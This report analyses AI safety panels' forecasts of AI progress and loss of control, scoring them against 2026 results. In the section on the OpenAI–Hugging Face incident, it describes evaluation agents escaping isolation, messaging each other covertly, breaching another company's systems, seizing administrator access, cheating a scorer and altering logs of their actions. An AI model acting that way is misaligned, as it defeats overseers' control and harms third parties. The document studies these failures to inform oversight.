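Forecasters who expect slower progress usually point to bottlenecks, but the physical ones look manageable until about 2030. Bengio and colleagues report that the largest training runs will then need 4 to 16 gigawatts of power. Hobbs and colleagues use a figure of about 6 gigawatts, nearly a third of what all data centres in the United States consume today. The Safety Report says that American power supplies can probably support runs of about 10 gigawatts if developers spread them over several sites. It also says that chip production could allow training runs 100,000 times larger than GPT-4's, ten times what the current trend requires.

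Data is a more complicated constraint. The public internet contains roughly 10 trillion tokens of high-quality text (tokens are the word fragments that models process), and developers already use close to that amount. They can add images and video, or have models generate new training data. Generated data works well in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers. In fields such as creative writing or strategic planning, mistakes in generated data can build up from one model to the next until the models deteriorate.

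Money may run out before power or chips do. The compute for a leading training run cost about $500 million in 2025, and Hobbs and colleagues report that such costs have risen 2.8-fold a year. At that rate, one run in 2030 would cost about $86 billion. Investors will pay this only if they expect people to buy the resulting AI, and Bengio and colleagues note that many businesses are struggling to use AI well.

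The UN Panel's figures suggest that investors are still willing to fund AI. Capital spending by the largest cloud companies rose from about $150 billion in 2023 to a projected $770 billion in 2026. Over the same period, leading AI companies' annual revenue rose from about $2 billion to more than $70 billion. Revenue has grown much faster than spending, but it is still only about a tenth as large. The comparison is rough, because cloud companies also earn money from their data centres in other ways. If investment fell, developers would depend more on improving their algorithms, and that progress might slow too. Some research suggests that the most important recent advances in algorithms bring large gains only in large models, although other studies conflict with this.

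### Sudden jumps in ability

Even when compute grows smoothly, some AI abilities, such as adding large numbers, can appear abruptly. Researchers call these "emergent capabilities." Bengio and colleagues report that experts disagree about how unpredictable these jumps are. One paper they cite, "Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023), argues that many jumps result from the way researchers score the tests.

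A model's test score can rise sharply while its underlying skill improves gradually. Suppose a task has ten steps, and a model gets credit only if every step is right. A model that gets each step right 80% of the time completes the task in 11% of attempts. At 90% per step it succeeds in 35% of attempts, and at 99% in 90%. A researcher who had measured the individual steps would have expected the rise.

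This helps evaluators who know which steps to measure, but it is only partly reassuring, because many dangerous tasks are also all-or-nothing. A cyberattack that fails at the ninth of ten steps may do little harm, so a modest improvement in each step can make a harmless system dangerous. Not every jump comes from how tasks are scored, either. A new way of prompting or training a model can improve it without any change in size, and a forecast based only on compute will miss that.

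### Will AI speed up AI research?

The largest disagreement about timing is over what happens when AI systems do AI research. They already contribute to this work. The UN Panel cites a report that developers use AI to generate 75% of their new code, and Hobbs and colleagues describe AI systems that have found better algorithms for chip design and for training. If better AI produces better research, which then produces better AI, decades of progress could happen in years.

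AI can write a large share of the code without making research much faster. In trials at Microsoft, Accenture and another large company, programmers with AI assistants finished 26% more tasks, but in METR's 2025 trial, AI tools slowed experienced programmers down. Coding is also only part of the work. Suppose it takes 40% of the time needed for a typical advance, and choosing ideas and waiting for experiments takes the other 60%. Even if AI did all the coding instantly, research would go only 1.7 times as fast. To triple the speed, AI would have to eliminate two-thirds of the total time, so it would also have to take over much of the judgement about what to try.

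Experiments are the hardest part of AI research to speed up, because they need compute. AI companies already spend most of their compute budgets on research and development, and a thousand automated researchers would have to share the same chips. According to one study that Hobbs and colleagues cite, 60% to 95% of the gains in language models from 2012 to 2023 came from more compute, more data and larger models, and the rest came from better algorithms. Automated researchers could improve algorithms quickly, but they couldn't build power stations or chip factories as quickly. However, better algorithms also let researchers run more experiments on the same chips.

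Whether the loop becomes explosive depends on two opposing effects. Each improvement in AI makes the next research step quicker, but as researchers use up the easy ideas, the remaining ones take more work. Each doubling takes less time than the last if the first effect is stronger, as in the OECD's fourth scenario, and more time if the second is stronger, as in its "progress slows" scenario. Bengio and colleagues found very little evidence on which effect is stronger.

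Evaluators could look for an answer in longer tests. Many forecasters in the METR pilot already expected AI to beat people at day-long research tasks by 2027, so the forecasters found that milestone not very informative. They considered month-long, open-ended projects more informative, since these require an agent to choose its own questions and recover from failed ideas. Bengio and colleagues also suggest that governments monitor how fast algorithms improve. This would be a more direct sign of acceleration, but governments would need companies' unpublished research results to measure it.

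## What do they say about whether and when humans could lose control of AI?

Neither panel gives a year or a probability for losing control of AI, and they define loss of control differently. Both treat it as a separate risk from AI becoming very capable. AI could speed up its own development dramatically and still do what people tell it, so a forecast of very capable AI doesn't imply that people will lose control of it.

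### Has it happened yet?

In the 2026 Safety Report, Bengio and colleagues use "loss of control" for cases in which one or more AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control and regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, the September 2026 thematic brief from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, defines the term more broadly to cover any situation in which people "cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop" an autonomous AI system, however easily they might regain control.

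In July 2026, AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI escaped their closed environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems, though nobody had told them to. OpenAI took eleven days to notice, then stopped them. This was not loss of control by the Safety Report's definition, because people regained control without excessive harm or effort.

The incident was arguably a loss of control by the UN Panel's definition, because OpenAI failed to constrain its agents for those eleven days. One could object that OpenAI could have ended the evaluation at any time, and that failing to check on the agents is different from being unable to stop them. The word "reliably" in the definition allows both readings. The panel does not say that people lost control. It calls the incident a warning of "one possible route" to that outcome. It also declines to estimate the probability of "severe" loss of control, which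 implies that there are milder kinds.

Governments can recognise an event under the UN Panel's definition soon after it starts and count such events from year to year. The Safety Report's definition fits the outcome people fear most, but nobody could confirm that it had happened until serious attempts to regain control had failed. Experts asked when humans could lose control of AI may therefore give dates many years apart only because they are using different definitions.

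A graded scale would avoid the yes-or-no choice. *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening*, from the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American think tank, describes a scale that runs from Level 0, normal operation, to Level 5, a fundamental compromise of the mechanisms of control. IST lists the Hugging Face breach as its first "indication", meaning documented evidence that a worrying pattern occurs in practice. People would still argue about the right level, but they could agree that the situation had become worse without agreeing that it was a catastrophe.

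### Active and passive loss of control

The 2025 edition of the Safety Report distinguishes two ways of losing control. In active loss of control, AI systems behave in ways that undermine the people in charge, for instance by hiding what they do or resisting shutdown. In passive loss of control, people hand important decisions to AI and stop overseeing it, either because the decisions are too fast or complicated to follow or because people have come to trust the system.

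Passive loss of control can happen even when an AI does what it is told. Suppose a tax office lets software assess every return and, over ten years, loses the staff who knew how to do it by hand. The software may do exactly what the office asked, but the office can no longer check the assessments or easily go back to doing them itself.

Active loss of control depends on AI systems gaining abilities they may not have yet. Passive loss of control depends mostly on how quickly organisations adopt AI, so it could begin with today's models, and it would probably have no clear starting date. The panels' statements about timing mostly concern active loss of control, as does the rest of this section.

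### Three conditions, three kinds of uncertainty

Both panels say an AI system would need three things for humans to lose control of it: the capability to escape or resist control, a propensity to use that capability harmfully, and an environment that gives it the opportunity. Bengio, speaking as co-chair of the UN Panel, described these conditions as "a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it, and an environment that allows it".

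All three conditions have to hold for the same system at the same time, so the date depends on whichever comes last. The conditions also influence each other, because a more capable system is better at finding weaknesses in its environment and at hiding bad tendencies from its developers. Suppose each condition has a 50% chance of being true by 2030. The chance of all three would be 12.5% if they were independent, but 50% if capability always brought the other two with it. An expert could therefore accept all three estimates and still be unsure of the combined chance by a factor of four.

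Capability is the easiest of the three to track. Time horizons give a rough idea of how fast agents are improving, and the 2025 edition lists abilities that could help a system undermine control, including planning, hacking, persuasion and copying itself to other computers. Nobody knows how much of each ability a system would need to defeat people determined to stop it, so forecasters can extend the trend but have no agreed threshold to compare it with.

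There isn't even a trend to extrapolate for propensity. Developers shape a model's tendencies during training, often without meaning to, and two models with similar abilities may behave quite differently. The UN Panel's brief explains two of the ways this happens. In reward hacking, a model earns its reward by a route the developers didn't intend. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives the well-known example of an AI that, in a boat-racing game, kept circling to collect the same targets and never finished the race. In reward tampering, the model interferes with the process that assigns the reward. If either succeeds during training, the model becomes more likely to do it again. Evaluators can try to measure the resulting tendencies, but their measurements are less reliable when models recognise that they are being tested.

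The environment depends on people's decisions about how much access an agent gets, who monitors it and how fast they react. A company can change these quickly, for better or worse, so they can't be predicted from research on AI systems alone. In April and June 2025, IST ran exercises in which participants responded to an imagined loss of control at a leading developer. It concluded that monitoring and response lagged well behind what current and near-future models could do.

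### How the wording changed

| Document | Current systems | Likelihood and timing |
|---|---|---|
| Interim report, May 2024 | No significant risk, because their capabilities are limited | Experts disagree, and there is no agreed method for estimating either |
| 2025 edition, January 2025 | Lack the necessary capabilities, with modest progress towards them | Experts disagree; "unusually ambiguous" |
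| 2026 edition, February 2026 | Early signs of the capabilities, but below the level needed | Experts disagree; "unusually ambiguous" |
| UN Preliminary Report, July 2026 | No scientific guarantee that agents will follow instructions | Risk "grows significantly" as agents get more freedom; no date |
| UN thematic brief, September 2026 | All three conditions came together in one incident | No estimate of either |

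The Safety Report's definition of loss of control changed with each edition. The interim report described a future in which society could no longer meaningfully constrain some advanced agents, even once it was clear that they were causing harm. The 2025 edition required that there be "no clear path to regaining control". The 2026 edition is slightly broader, requiring that regaining control be "extremely costly or impossible". For example, if people could stop a rogue system only by shutting down a large part of the internet for a month, the 2026 definition would apply but the 2025 one would not, because the path to regaining control would be clear but ruinous.

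The interim report said that some experts considered loss of control a low-likelihood risk that deserved attention because it would be so severe. The 2025 edition changed this to a "modest-likelihood" risk. Expert opinion may have shifted, or the new term may only have seemed more neutral. Readers can't tell which, because neither term has a published range.

Between 2024 and February 2026, the Safety Report's description of current systems became gradually less reassuring, while its statements about timing hardly changed. The report gained evidence about the separate conditions but still lacked a method for turning that evidence into a probability or a date, a gap the interim report had noted.

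In July, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI considered whether anyone could guarantee that agents would obey, whereas the Safety Report had considered whether existing systems could cause loss of control. The panel concluded that nobody could guarantee it. This is true, but it would be true at almost any level of risk, since engineers can't guarantee that a bridge will never fall either. Rudaw, a Kurdish news outlet, reported the finding as "no scientific guarantee that artificial intelligence will remain under human control". That is a bigger claim, because an agent can ignore an instruction and still be easy to switch off. Rudaw also reported the panel's finding that some AI systems had resisted attempts to shut them down, which researchers have mostly seen in situations they constructed, not in ordinary use.

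### What happened at OpenAI and Hugging Face

The incident had already begun when the panel published that report on 1 July. In May and June, OpenAI was training several research models it did not plan to release. It ran many copies as agents, most of which were supposed to work alone and without internet access. According to OpenAI, some agents found a way to leave messages for one another on 12 May and reached the internet two weeks later. An internal team noticed some of this in late May, but the leaders who later handled the security response did not know how significant it was.

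There were other chances to intervene. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity on 27 June, and the staff on call decided they did not need to stop the evaluation. In early July the agents' activity caused an outage. OpenAI's security team closed one known weakness and rebuilt the affected service, which happened to erase the message board, and the evaluations resumed.

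ExploitGym, the evaluation at the centre of the incident, measures how well a model can break into software through a specified flaw. Its creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the target programs can't be broken into that way, so many agents had impossible tasks. On 8 July one of them set up a new message board and asked for help. Over the next five days, about 1,200 agents used it to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. These figures come from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

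The agents broke into Hugging Face's servers to try to raise their scores on their tasks. Within hours, they had worked out how to produce correct answers without solving the tasks. But they believed the automatic scorer would also check how they had found the answers, and they hoped Hugging Face held information about how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so the attack could not have raised their scores.

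Hugging Face cut the agents off on 13 July and announced the intrusion three days later, without knowing whose they were. Meanwhile, some agents went further into OpenAI's own research systems and gained administrator access to one computer cluster. An alert on 19 July led OpenAI to stop the evaluation. OpenAI linked its agents to the Hugging Face intrusion the next day and admitted its involvement on 21 July. The known damage was limited. Scientific American quotes Hugging Face as saying that the intruder accessed "several credentials" and "a limited set of internal datasets", with no sign of changes to its public models.

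Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to control AI systems, spent six days at OpenAI. METR took no payment but accepted about $400,000 worth of free computing for the analysis. OpenAI set the dates and agreed on seven questions with METR. Six were close to questions METR had already published, and OpenAI asked for the seventh. OpenAI could remove confidential details from the report. METR states that, apart from passages marked in the text, OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions.

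The investigators could not question the main model involved. They had about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning, many of them millions of words or word fragments long, so they relied on AI agents to read most of the material. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public OpenAI model that had also carried out about 5% of the attack. METR found mistakes in the agents' work, expects there are more, and can't rule out that the agents lied. This is a small example of how passive loss of control could begin, because three careful people handed over part of their oversight when there was too much to read, and they could not fully check the results.

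### What the incident shows about capability

The evidence is strongest for capability. The agents found and combined previously unknown flaws in two companies' systems, with some looking for weaknesses while others coordinated. METR thinks the group reached several goals that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone. Tests of single agents may therefore underestimate what many agents can do together, and forecasts based on those tests would then predict dangerous capabilities later than they will arrive.

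Severe loss of control would take much more than the agents managed in July. They succeeded while hardly anyone was watching, and Hugging Face was able to shut them out. To stay out of control, a system would have to keep running and find new resources while its developer, other companies and probably several governments tried to stop it. The agents were also fairly disorganised. They ignored each other's requests to wait, confused one another's identities, and sometimes broke their own tools. METR isn't sure how much coordinating helped them and how much it distracted them.

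### What it shows about propensity

People disagree most about why the agents did it. Fortune (2026) pointed out that the agents had not chosen the underlying goal, because OpenAI had given them a hacking test and deliberately reduced their safeguards. Some commentators concluded that the models had simply followed instructions too literally. *The OpenAI models that hacked Hugging Face*, a LessWrong essay, argues instead that the models were trying to please the grader. It cites experiments in which OpenAI models without safety training became more likely to side with a grader against the wishes of a user or developer, but accepts that these don't prove what happened in July.

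METR's findings fit the second explanation better. The instructions told agents to use only the specified flaw and warned that any other method would fail. The agents discussed this rule at length and put enormous effort into getting around it. Many also recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task and unethical. Over 90% of the 533 agents already active on the message board soon joined in anyway. A few refused, and OpenAI describes some that tried to stop others from copying private data.

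The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI draws a broader conclusion. It is especially worried that the way developers now train agents may give them aims that nobody assigned. There is some support for this. METR found agents that risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group, and OpenAI found others that had stopped thinking about their tasks and were collecting access and passwords that might be useful to everyone. However, nearly all of this behavior was still aimed at passing a test. The incident is good evidence that agents can drift away from an assigned task under pressure and alongside other agents, but much weaker evidence that they have lasting aims they would pursue against people in other settings.

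The evidence on concealment is similarly mixed. The panel found that agents cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it. At least 20% of the agents in METR's records showed a clear interest in altering the record of their own actions, and about 7% managed to do so, in small and obvious trials. But the evaluator was a computer program, and Greenblatt (2026), the Redwood member of the team, wrote in a summary of the full report that agents "only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans". This is somewhat reassuring about the agents' intentions but less so about their abilities, since a falsified record would mislead a human reader too.

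In later tests, OpenAI found that a model's tendency to break into infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when it ran with the instructions and software of the public ChatGPT product. The July figures are therefore a poor guide to what customers would see. But even a hundredfold reduction may not be enough at scale. If the share of agents that misbehaved fell from 5% to 0.05%, a company running a million agents would still have 500 that misbehaved. OpenAI was also testing its own models, so the usual doubts about such tests apply.

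Bengio says misaligned goals have also appeared elsewhere, and reported incidents support this. *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) covers disclosures from September, including one in which an agent removed an "obligation to be subservient". METR mentions that other companies' agents have also improvised message boards. But a list of incidents doesn't show how often they occur, because nobody outside the companies knows how many agents ran without trouble.

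### What it shows about the environment

Much of what happened was due to the evaluation environment, to which OpenAI had not extended the monitors it used elsewhere. When OpenAI later ran its current monitoring system on the records, it found that the system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face. Because of this and the missed signs in May and June, critics such as Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, see mainly a corporate failure.

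The UN Panel partly agrees, calling the neglect of basic cybersecurity the "default interpretation" of the incident. Bengio's remark that the three conditions came together "in a real system, not a laboratory" needs some qualification for the same reason. Hugging Face was real and had not agreed to an experiment, but the agents came from an unreleased research model in a test with reduced safeguards.

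If ordinary precautions would have stopped the agents, then people can probably still control systems of this kind when they try. But OpenAI has more money and more safety staff than almost any other developer, and it still missed several warnings over two months. OpenAI expects other models, including openly available ones, to reach comparable capabilities soon. Anyone forecasting the third condition therefore has to consider the least careful organisation with a capable enough model, and more organisations will have such models each year.

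### Why the panel makes no prediction

The panel infers from this that stopping the agents in July "is no assurance" that people can control more capable ones. The inference is sound, and would be even after many such successes. If developers had contained all of 20 similar incidents, the chance of failing to contain the next one could still be as high as 14%, by a standard statistical calculation. Even that limit assumes that the next agents are like the earlier ones. Future agents may be better at hiding their activity and may understand the safeguards well enough to plan around them, so past successes are weaker evidence than the calculation suggests.

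Because of the same gap, July's events can't be used to predict a disaster. Predicting a situation that people can't reverse means assuming that the agents would have further abilities and be willing to do much greater harm. The investigators did not test that willingness. METR's agreement with OpenAI did not cover whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, whether their behaviour was part of a broader pattern, or how it arose in training. The probability of severe loss of control depends heavily on the answers, so the panel was right not to estimate it.

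It was also right to add that uncertainty is not evidence of safety. A government that hears "we can't estimate the risk" may treat the risk as zero, as some readers of the 2007 climate report did with the ice loss it left out. The panel's press release is less careful elsewhere, stating that "the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling" without giving a level of confidence. One incident in which a company left many of its safeguards switched off is little evidence of how well those safeguards work when they are on.

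OpenAI and one of the investigators both call the incident a warning shot. The investigator's personal essay, *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, adds that it "might be the last one we get". That could prove true if more capable agents learn to avoid the kind of conspicuous activity that caused the outage in early July. Investigating the three questions that METR could not examine might reveal signs of this, because all three concern propensity, the condition outsiders know least about.

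## Have their judgements about timing held up?

The panels have given no date for loss of control, so there is none to check. They have made or cited a few statements about how quickly AI would improve, and by December 2026 some had clearly underestimated the pace. Others are still open, and many are too vague to score.

### Which statements can readers score?

These judgements are hard to score because they rule out few outcomes or give no date. In the interim report, Bengio and his co-authors described experts who expected anything from a slowdown to extremely rapid progress, so almost any result would match some expert's view. The 2025 edition gave an equally wide range for the "coming months and years", and the 2026 edition's range for 2030 runs from a plateau to dramatic acceleration. The UN Panel expects agents to complete tasks that take days or weeks "soon" if current trends continue,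 but gives no year.

Projections that start with "if the trend continues" are similarly hard to prove wrong, because a missed date can be explained by saying that the trend stopped. But most readers probably take them as forecasts, so it is fair to check them as forecasts. Surveys are the easiest to score because they usually give a measure, a date and a probability.

Scoring forecasts early also creates a bias. Most of the dates forecast in the 2026 edition fall in 2027 or later. A forecast can be shown to be too slow before its date, if AI reaches the milestone early, but it can't be shown to be too fast until that date has passed. Scoring the forecasts in December 2026 will therefore make forecasters look too cautious even if they were not too cautious overall.

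| Statement | Date | Position in December 2026 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024: some experts expect a slowdown, others possibly extremely rapid progress | None | Rapid progress in mathematics and software | Not scorable |
| 2025: the pace "may remain high or even accelerate" | None | Remained high | Right, but hard to get wrong |
| 2026: 50% chance of 55% on FrontierMath | End of 2027 | 88% by July 2026, on corrected problems | Too slow |
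| 2026: 50% chance of 75% on FrontierMath | End of 2030 | As above | Too slow |
| 2026: hours-long software tasks at 80% success | 2027–2028 | About three hours in May 2026 | Too slow |
| 2026: days-long software tasks at 80% success | 2030 | Some far larger projects finished under supervision | Open, probably too slow |
| 2026: 20% (experts) or 8% (superforecasters) chance of six years' progress in two | Before 2029 | No clear sign of it | Open |
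| 2026: self-driving vehicles still in limited use | 2030 | Roughly 0.5% of US ride-hailing trips | Open, on course |

### The FrontierMath forecast

FrontierMath is a set of mostly unpublished mathematics problems maintained by Epoch AI. A typical problem takes a specialist several hours, and the hardest take days. In the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues cite a survey in which experts estimated a 50% chance that AI would solve 55% of "undergraduate-level" problems by 2027 and 75% by 2030.

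The survey question, which Murphy and colleagues print in full, covered harder problems than that description suggests. It included Tiers 1 to 3 of the benchmark but not Tier 4, the most difficult. Only a quarter of the problems in Tiers 1 to 3 are at the level of a strong undergraduate or an olympiad contestant. Half need graduate training, and the rest need an expert in the specific field. The technical supplement to the 2026 edition gives roughly this mix, so "undergraduate-level" was probably a slip. The deadlines were 1 January 2028 and 1 January 2031, so "by 2027" means by the end of 2027.

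In July 2026 the UN Panel reported a best score of 88% on Tiers 1 to 3. The forecast covered the same tiers, but probably not the same problems. In May, Epoch AI reported on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page that a review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the benchmark. On 12 June it corrected 123 problems in Tiers 1 to 3 and removed five, leaving 295, according to its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*. So 128 of the original 300 problems, or 43%, had been faulty. The correction raised scores across the board but left the ranking of models much the same, according to Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*.

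If every fault had made the official answer wrong, a perfect mathematician would have scored only 57% on the old version. The real limit was probably higher, since some faults may not have changed the answer, but a score of 88% almost certainly comes from the corrected version.

This matters because, under the survey's rules, the Forecasting Research Institute will have models tested on the original April 2025 set if the problems change. Suppose a model solves 88% of the corrected problems. If the institute grades it by the old answers, in the worst case it would fail all 128 faulty problems and solve 88% of the other 172. Its score would then be about 50% of the original 300, below even the first mark. If the institute accepts the corrected answers and counts only the five removed problems as automatic failures, the same model scores about 87%.

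The experts were trying to predict how good AI would become at mathematics, and the second way of marking is closer to that. By that measure, AI had passed both median forecasts by July 2026, about 18 months before the first deadline and four and a half years before the second. One result above a median would mean little, because a good forecaster's median is too low about half the time, but passing the 2030 median in 2026 is a much bigger miss. Only about 23% of the experts had a median forecast of 90% or more for 2030, and the public's median was 50%.

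Some of this apparent leap came from the correction. The best score at the end of 2025 was 40.7%, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*. If the highest possible score on the old version was 57%, models were already solving about 71% of the sound problems by then. The real improvement over the next six months may therefore have been closer to 17 percentage points than to 47. The experts in the survey had even less information, because when they answered, the best published score was 19% and nobody had yet reported the test's faults.

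OpenAI paid for the development of FrontierMath and has exclusive access to some of the problems, so its own models' scores call for caution. But its later results make it unlikely that the July figure was a fluke. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement reports 98% on Tier 4, which the survey had left out as a separate and harder set.

The same panel of experts also made forecasts about the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous mathematical problems of which only one had been solved. They gave a 10% chance that AI would solve another, or substantially help to, by the end of 2027, and a 60% chance by 2040. In November 2026, AI produced or contributed to a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the remaining six. Under the survey's rules, the proof counts only once the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers the prizes, reports that the problem has been solved. If people wrote the proof with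 help from AI, a panel of mathematicians must also agree that the AI's contribution was original and important. Events with a 10% chance do happen, so the estimate may still have been reasonable, but this is another case in which AI advanced faster than the experts expected.

### Software tasks that take days

Bengio and colleagues extrapolated a trend to project that AI would be able to complete software tasks lasting hours by 2027 or 2028, and days by 2030. That trend implies a time horizon of about 50 minutes, at an 80% success rate, by May 2026. METR's figure for Mythos that month was just over three hours.

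So agents reached hours-long tasks at least seven months before the projected period began. The size of the gap is uncertain because METR's estimates for the newest models are imprecise. The result was also close to what forecasters expected for the end of 2026. In a spring survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median forecast for the longest time horizon by then was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public.

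At doubling times of four to seven months, the Mythos figure would reach a full 40-hour week between August 2027 and July 2028, well before 2030. Some projects from 2026 were already much larger. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026), by the programmer Jarred Sumner, describes converting about 535,000 lines of code from one programming language to another in 11 days, with one engineer supervising Anthropic's Claude. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (2026), by Engineer's Codex, describes a similar project at GitHub that produced more than 800,000 lines in about three and a half months, with one engineer doing most of the supervising. That engineer put the AI bill at about $120,000 and estimated that the work would once have taken a whole team a year or two.

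These projects show that "days-long" was a modest target for some kinds of work. But a rewrite is unusually well suited to AI, because the old program shows exactly what the new one should do, and engineers can run both and compare the results. People also supervised the work throughout, whereas METR's agents work alone. Engineers who abandon a failed rewrite rarely write about it, so a few published successes don't reveal the success rate. It is therefore too early to judge the 2030 projection, though progress would have to slow sharply for it to prove too fast.

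The 2026 edition also stated that "reliable automation of long or complex tasks remains infeasible". This was out of date for programming within months, though it is still defensible if "reliable" means failing much less often than one time in five.

### Has AI sped up AI research?

In the pilot survey run with METR, experts gave a median 20% chance of a threefold acceleration over some two-year period before 2029, and superforecasters gave a median of 8%. The clearest evidence so far on whether such an acceleration has begun comes from Google DeepMind, which reported in October 2026 that it had found no significant speed-up in its own progress. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), AI wrote most of the company's production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. An internal index of the company's AI capabilities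 had risen at a steady rate. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and organisational investment.

DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, then appeared to say something different. In an interview published on 29 November, he called recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that helps to build its successors, a major factor in the company's recent gains (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026).

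Both statements can be true, because a lab may need more help every year to keep its pace as the easy ideas run out. If each improvement now takes twice as much work as before and AI does half of it, AI would be a major factor in every gain, but the index would rise no faster than it used to. Things may also have changed between October and late November, or Kavukcuoglu may have been speaking loosely. An executive has reasons to make the company's research sound impressive, or to make it sound ordinary if the company is worried about regulation.

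For the forecast, the index matters more than the share of work AI does, because the survey asked about the speed of progress. A steady index is some evidence against a threefold acceleration at DeepMind up to October. But it is one company's private measure, and other developers may be moving faster. More than two years remain before the deadline, but a two-year period that ends before 2029 must begin by the end of 2026. If the acceleration has not begun by then, it would have to be strong enough to make up for the slower months at the start of the period.

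### The 2022 tournament

Forecasts whose dates have passed are a fairer test, because they can have been wrong in either direction. The largest set comes from a tournament in 2022, in which 169 superforecasters and specialists answered questions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the 38 questions, out of 172, that had known outcomes. On AI, the forecasters had given these probabilities to what actually happened:

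| Outcome | Specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a set of competition problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

On the squared-error score, where lower is better, the superforecasters' answer on the Olympiad scores 0.95 and the specialists' scores 0.84. An answer of 50% would have scored 0.25. *Hurtling through 2026*, in which a forecaster checks their own predictions, reports that several AI systems got full marks at the 2026 Olympiad, whereas all of them had failed the hardest problem in 2025.

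These four outcomes all depended on how quickly language models would improve, so a forecaster who misjudged that would probably get all four wrong. Across all 38 questions, the superforecasters and the specialists were almost equally accurate.

On climate technology, both groups were too optimistic. The superforecasters' median forecast for the 2024 price of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $4.50 a kilogram, and the specialists' was $3.50. The actual price was $7.50. The superforecasters also expected machines to remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air each year, and the specialists expected 0.60 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million. So forecasters don't underestimate every technology. Hydrogen plants and carbon-capture machines have to be built and paid for one at a time, whereas a developer can improve a language model's test scores without building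 a new factory of its own.

Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple methods, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. Taking the median of many forecasts helped a good deal, but it still did not beat the trend method. This gives some support to the Safety Report's use of trends in software tasks. However, the simple methods did well partly because many questions were about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events, so they may have less of an advantage in a field that changes as fast as AI.

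### Do the errors lean one way?

Most of the wrong forecasts of test scores in mathematics and programming were too low. Besides the cases above, the median forecast from a panel of experts was that AI would score 33% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a benchmark of difficult programming problems, at the end of 2030. An OpenAI model reached 33% soon after the survey closed, as the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* acknowledges. The early-scoring bias can't explain misses that large, and it doesn't apply to the tournament forecasts, which were due when the institute scored them.

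Forecasts over shorter periods have done better. Epoch AI compared a survey's forecasts for 2025 with the results. Respondents expected a best score of 40% on FrontierMath, and the actual best was 40.7%. Their forecast for Cybench, a set of cybersecurity exercises, was 20 percentage points too low. A one-year forecast leaves less time for errors to build up, and people who fill in such surveys probably follow AI closely.

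The use of AI in the physical world may grow more slowly than forecast. Murphy and colleagues found that the median expert expected self-driving vehicles to provide 20% of American ride-hailing trips in 2030. In April 2025 the largest operator, Waymo, provided about 250,000 rides a week, or 0.27% of the total. By November 2026 it provided more than half a million, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026). If the total number of trips has stayed the same, that is about 0.5%, double Waymo's share 19 months earlier. At that rate, its share would reach only about 3% by the end of 2030. Other operators will add to this, but 20% looks hard to reach without much faster growth. The Safety Report's vaguer statement that use would still be "limited" is holding up better than the 20% figure from the same survey.

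Harms have also arrived unevenly. The interim report listed large effects on jobs, AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control as risks that "could emerge" as AI improved. AI-enabled hacking has clearly emerged, most visibly in the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face. The evidence on jobs is mixed. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) found no widespread displacement of American workers, though employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. The companies' tests for biological weapons risk were inconclusive, so nobody can say whether that danger came sooner or later than expected. The interim report gave no dates for any of the four risks, so none can be called late.

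Forecasters have not moved their dates steadily in one direction. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* tracks individual forecasters' dates for artificial general intelligence. Only one forecaster moved to an earlier date during 2025, but everyone who revised a forecast between January and April 2026 did so. If forecasters had known that their dates were consistently too late, they could already have chosen earlier ones in 2025.

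A government could reasonably expect AI to reach the next test score in mathematics or programming sooner than the median expert predicts. It has much less reason to apply the same correction to jobs, self-driving cars or loss of control, where there is little evidence or events have come later than predicted. It also can't identify the best judges of catastrophic risk by their forecasting records. In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between accuracy on the short-term questions and beliefs about threats to humanity by 2100. The next batch of questions can be scored in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. The specialists gave this a 9% chance and the superforecasters 1%.

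## How can governments act when the evidence may arrive too late?

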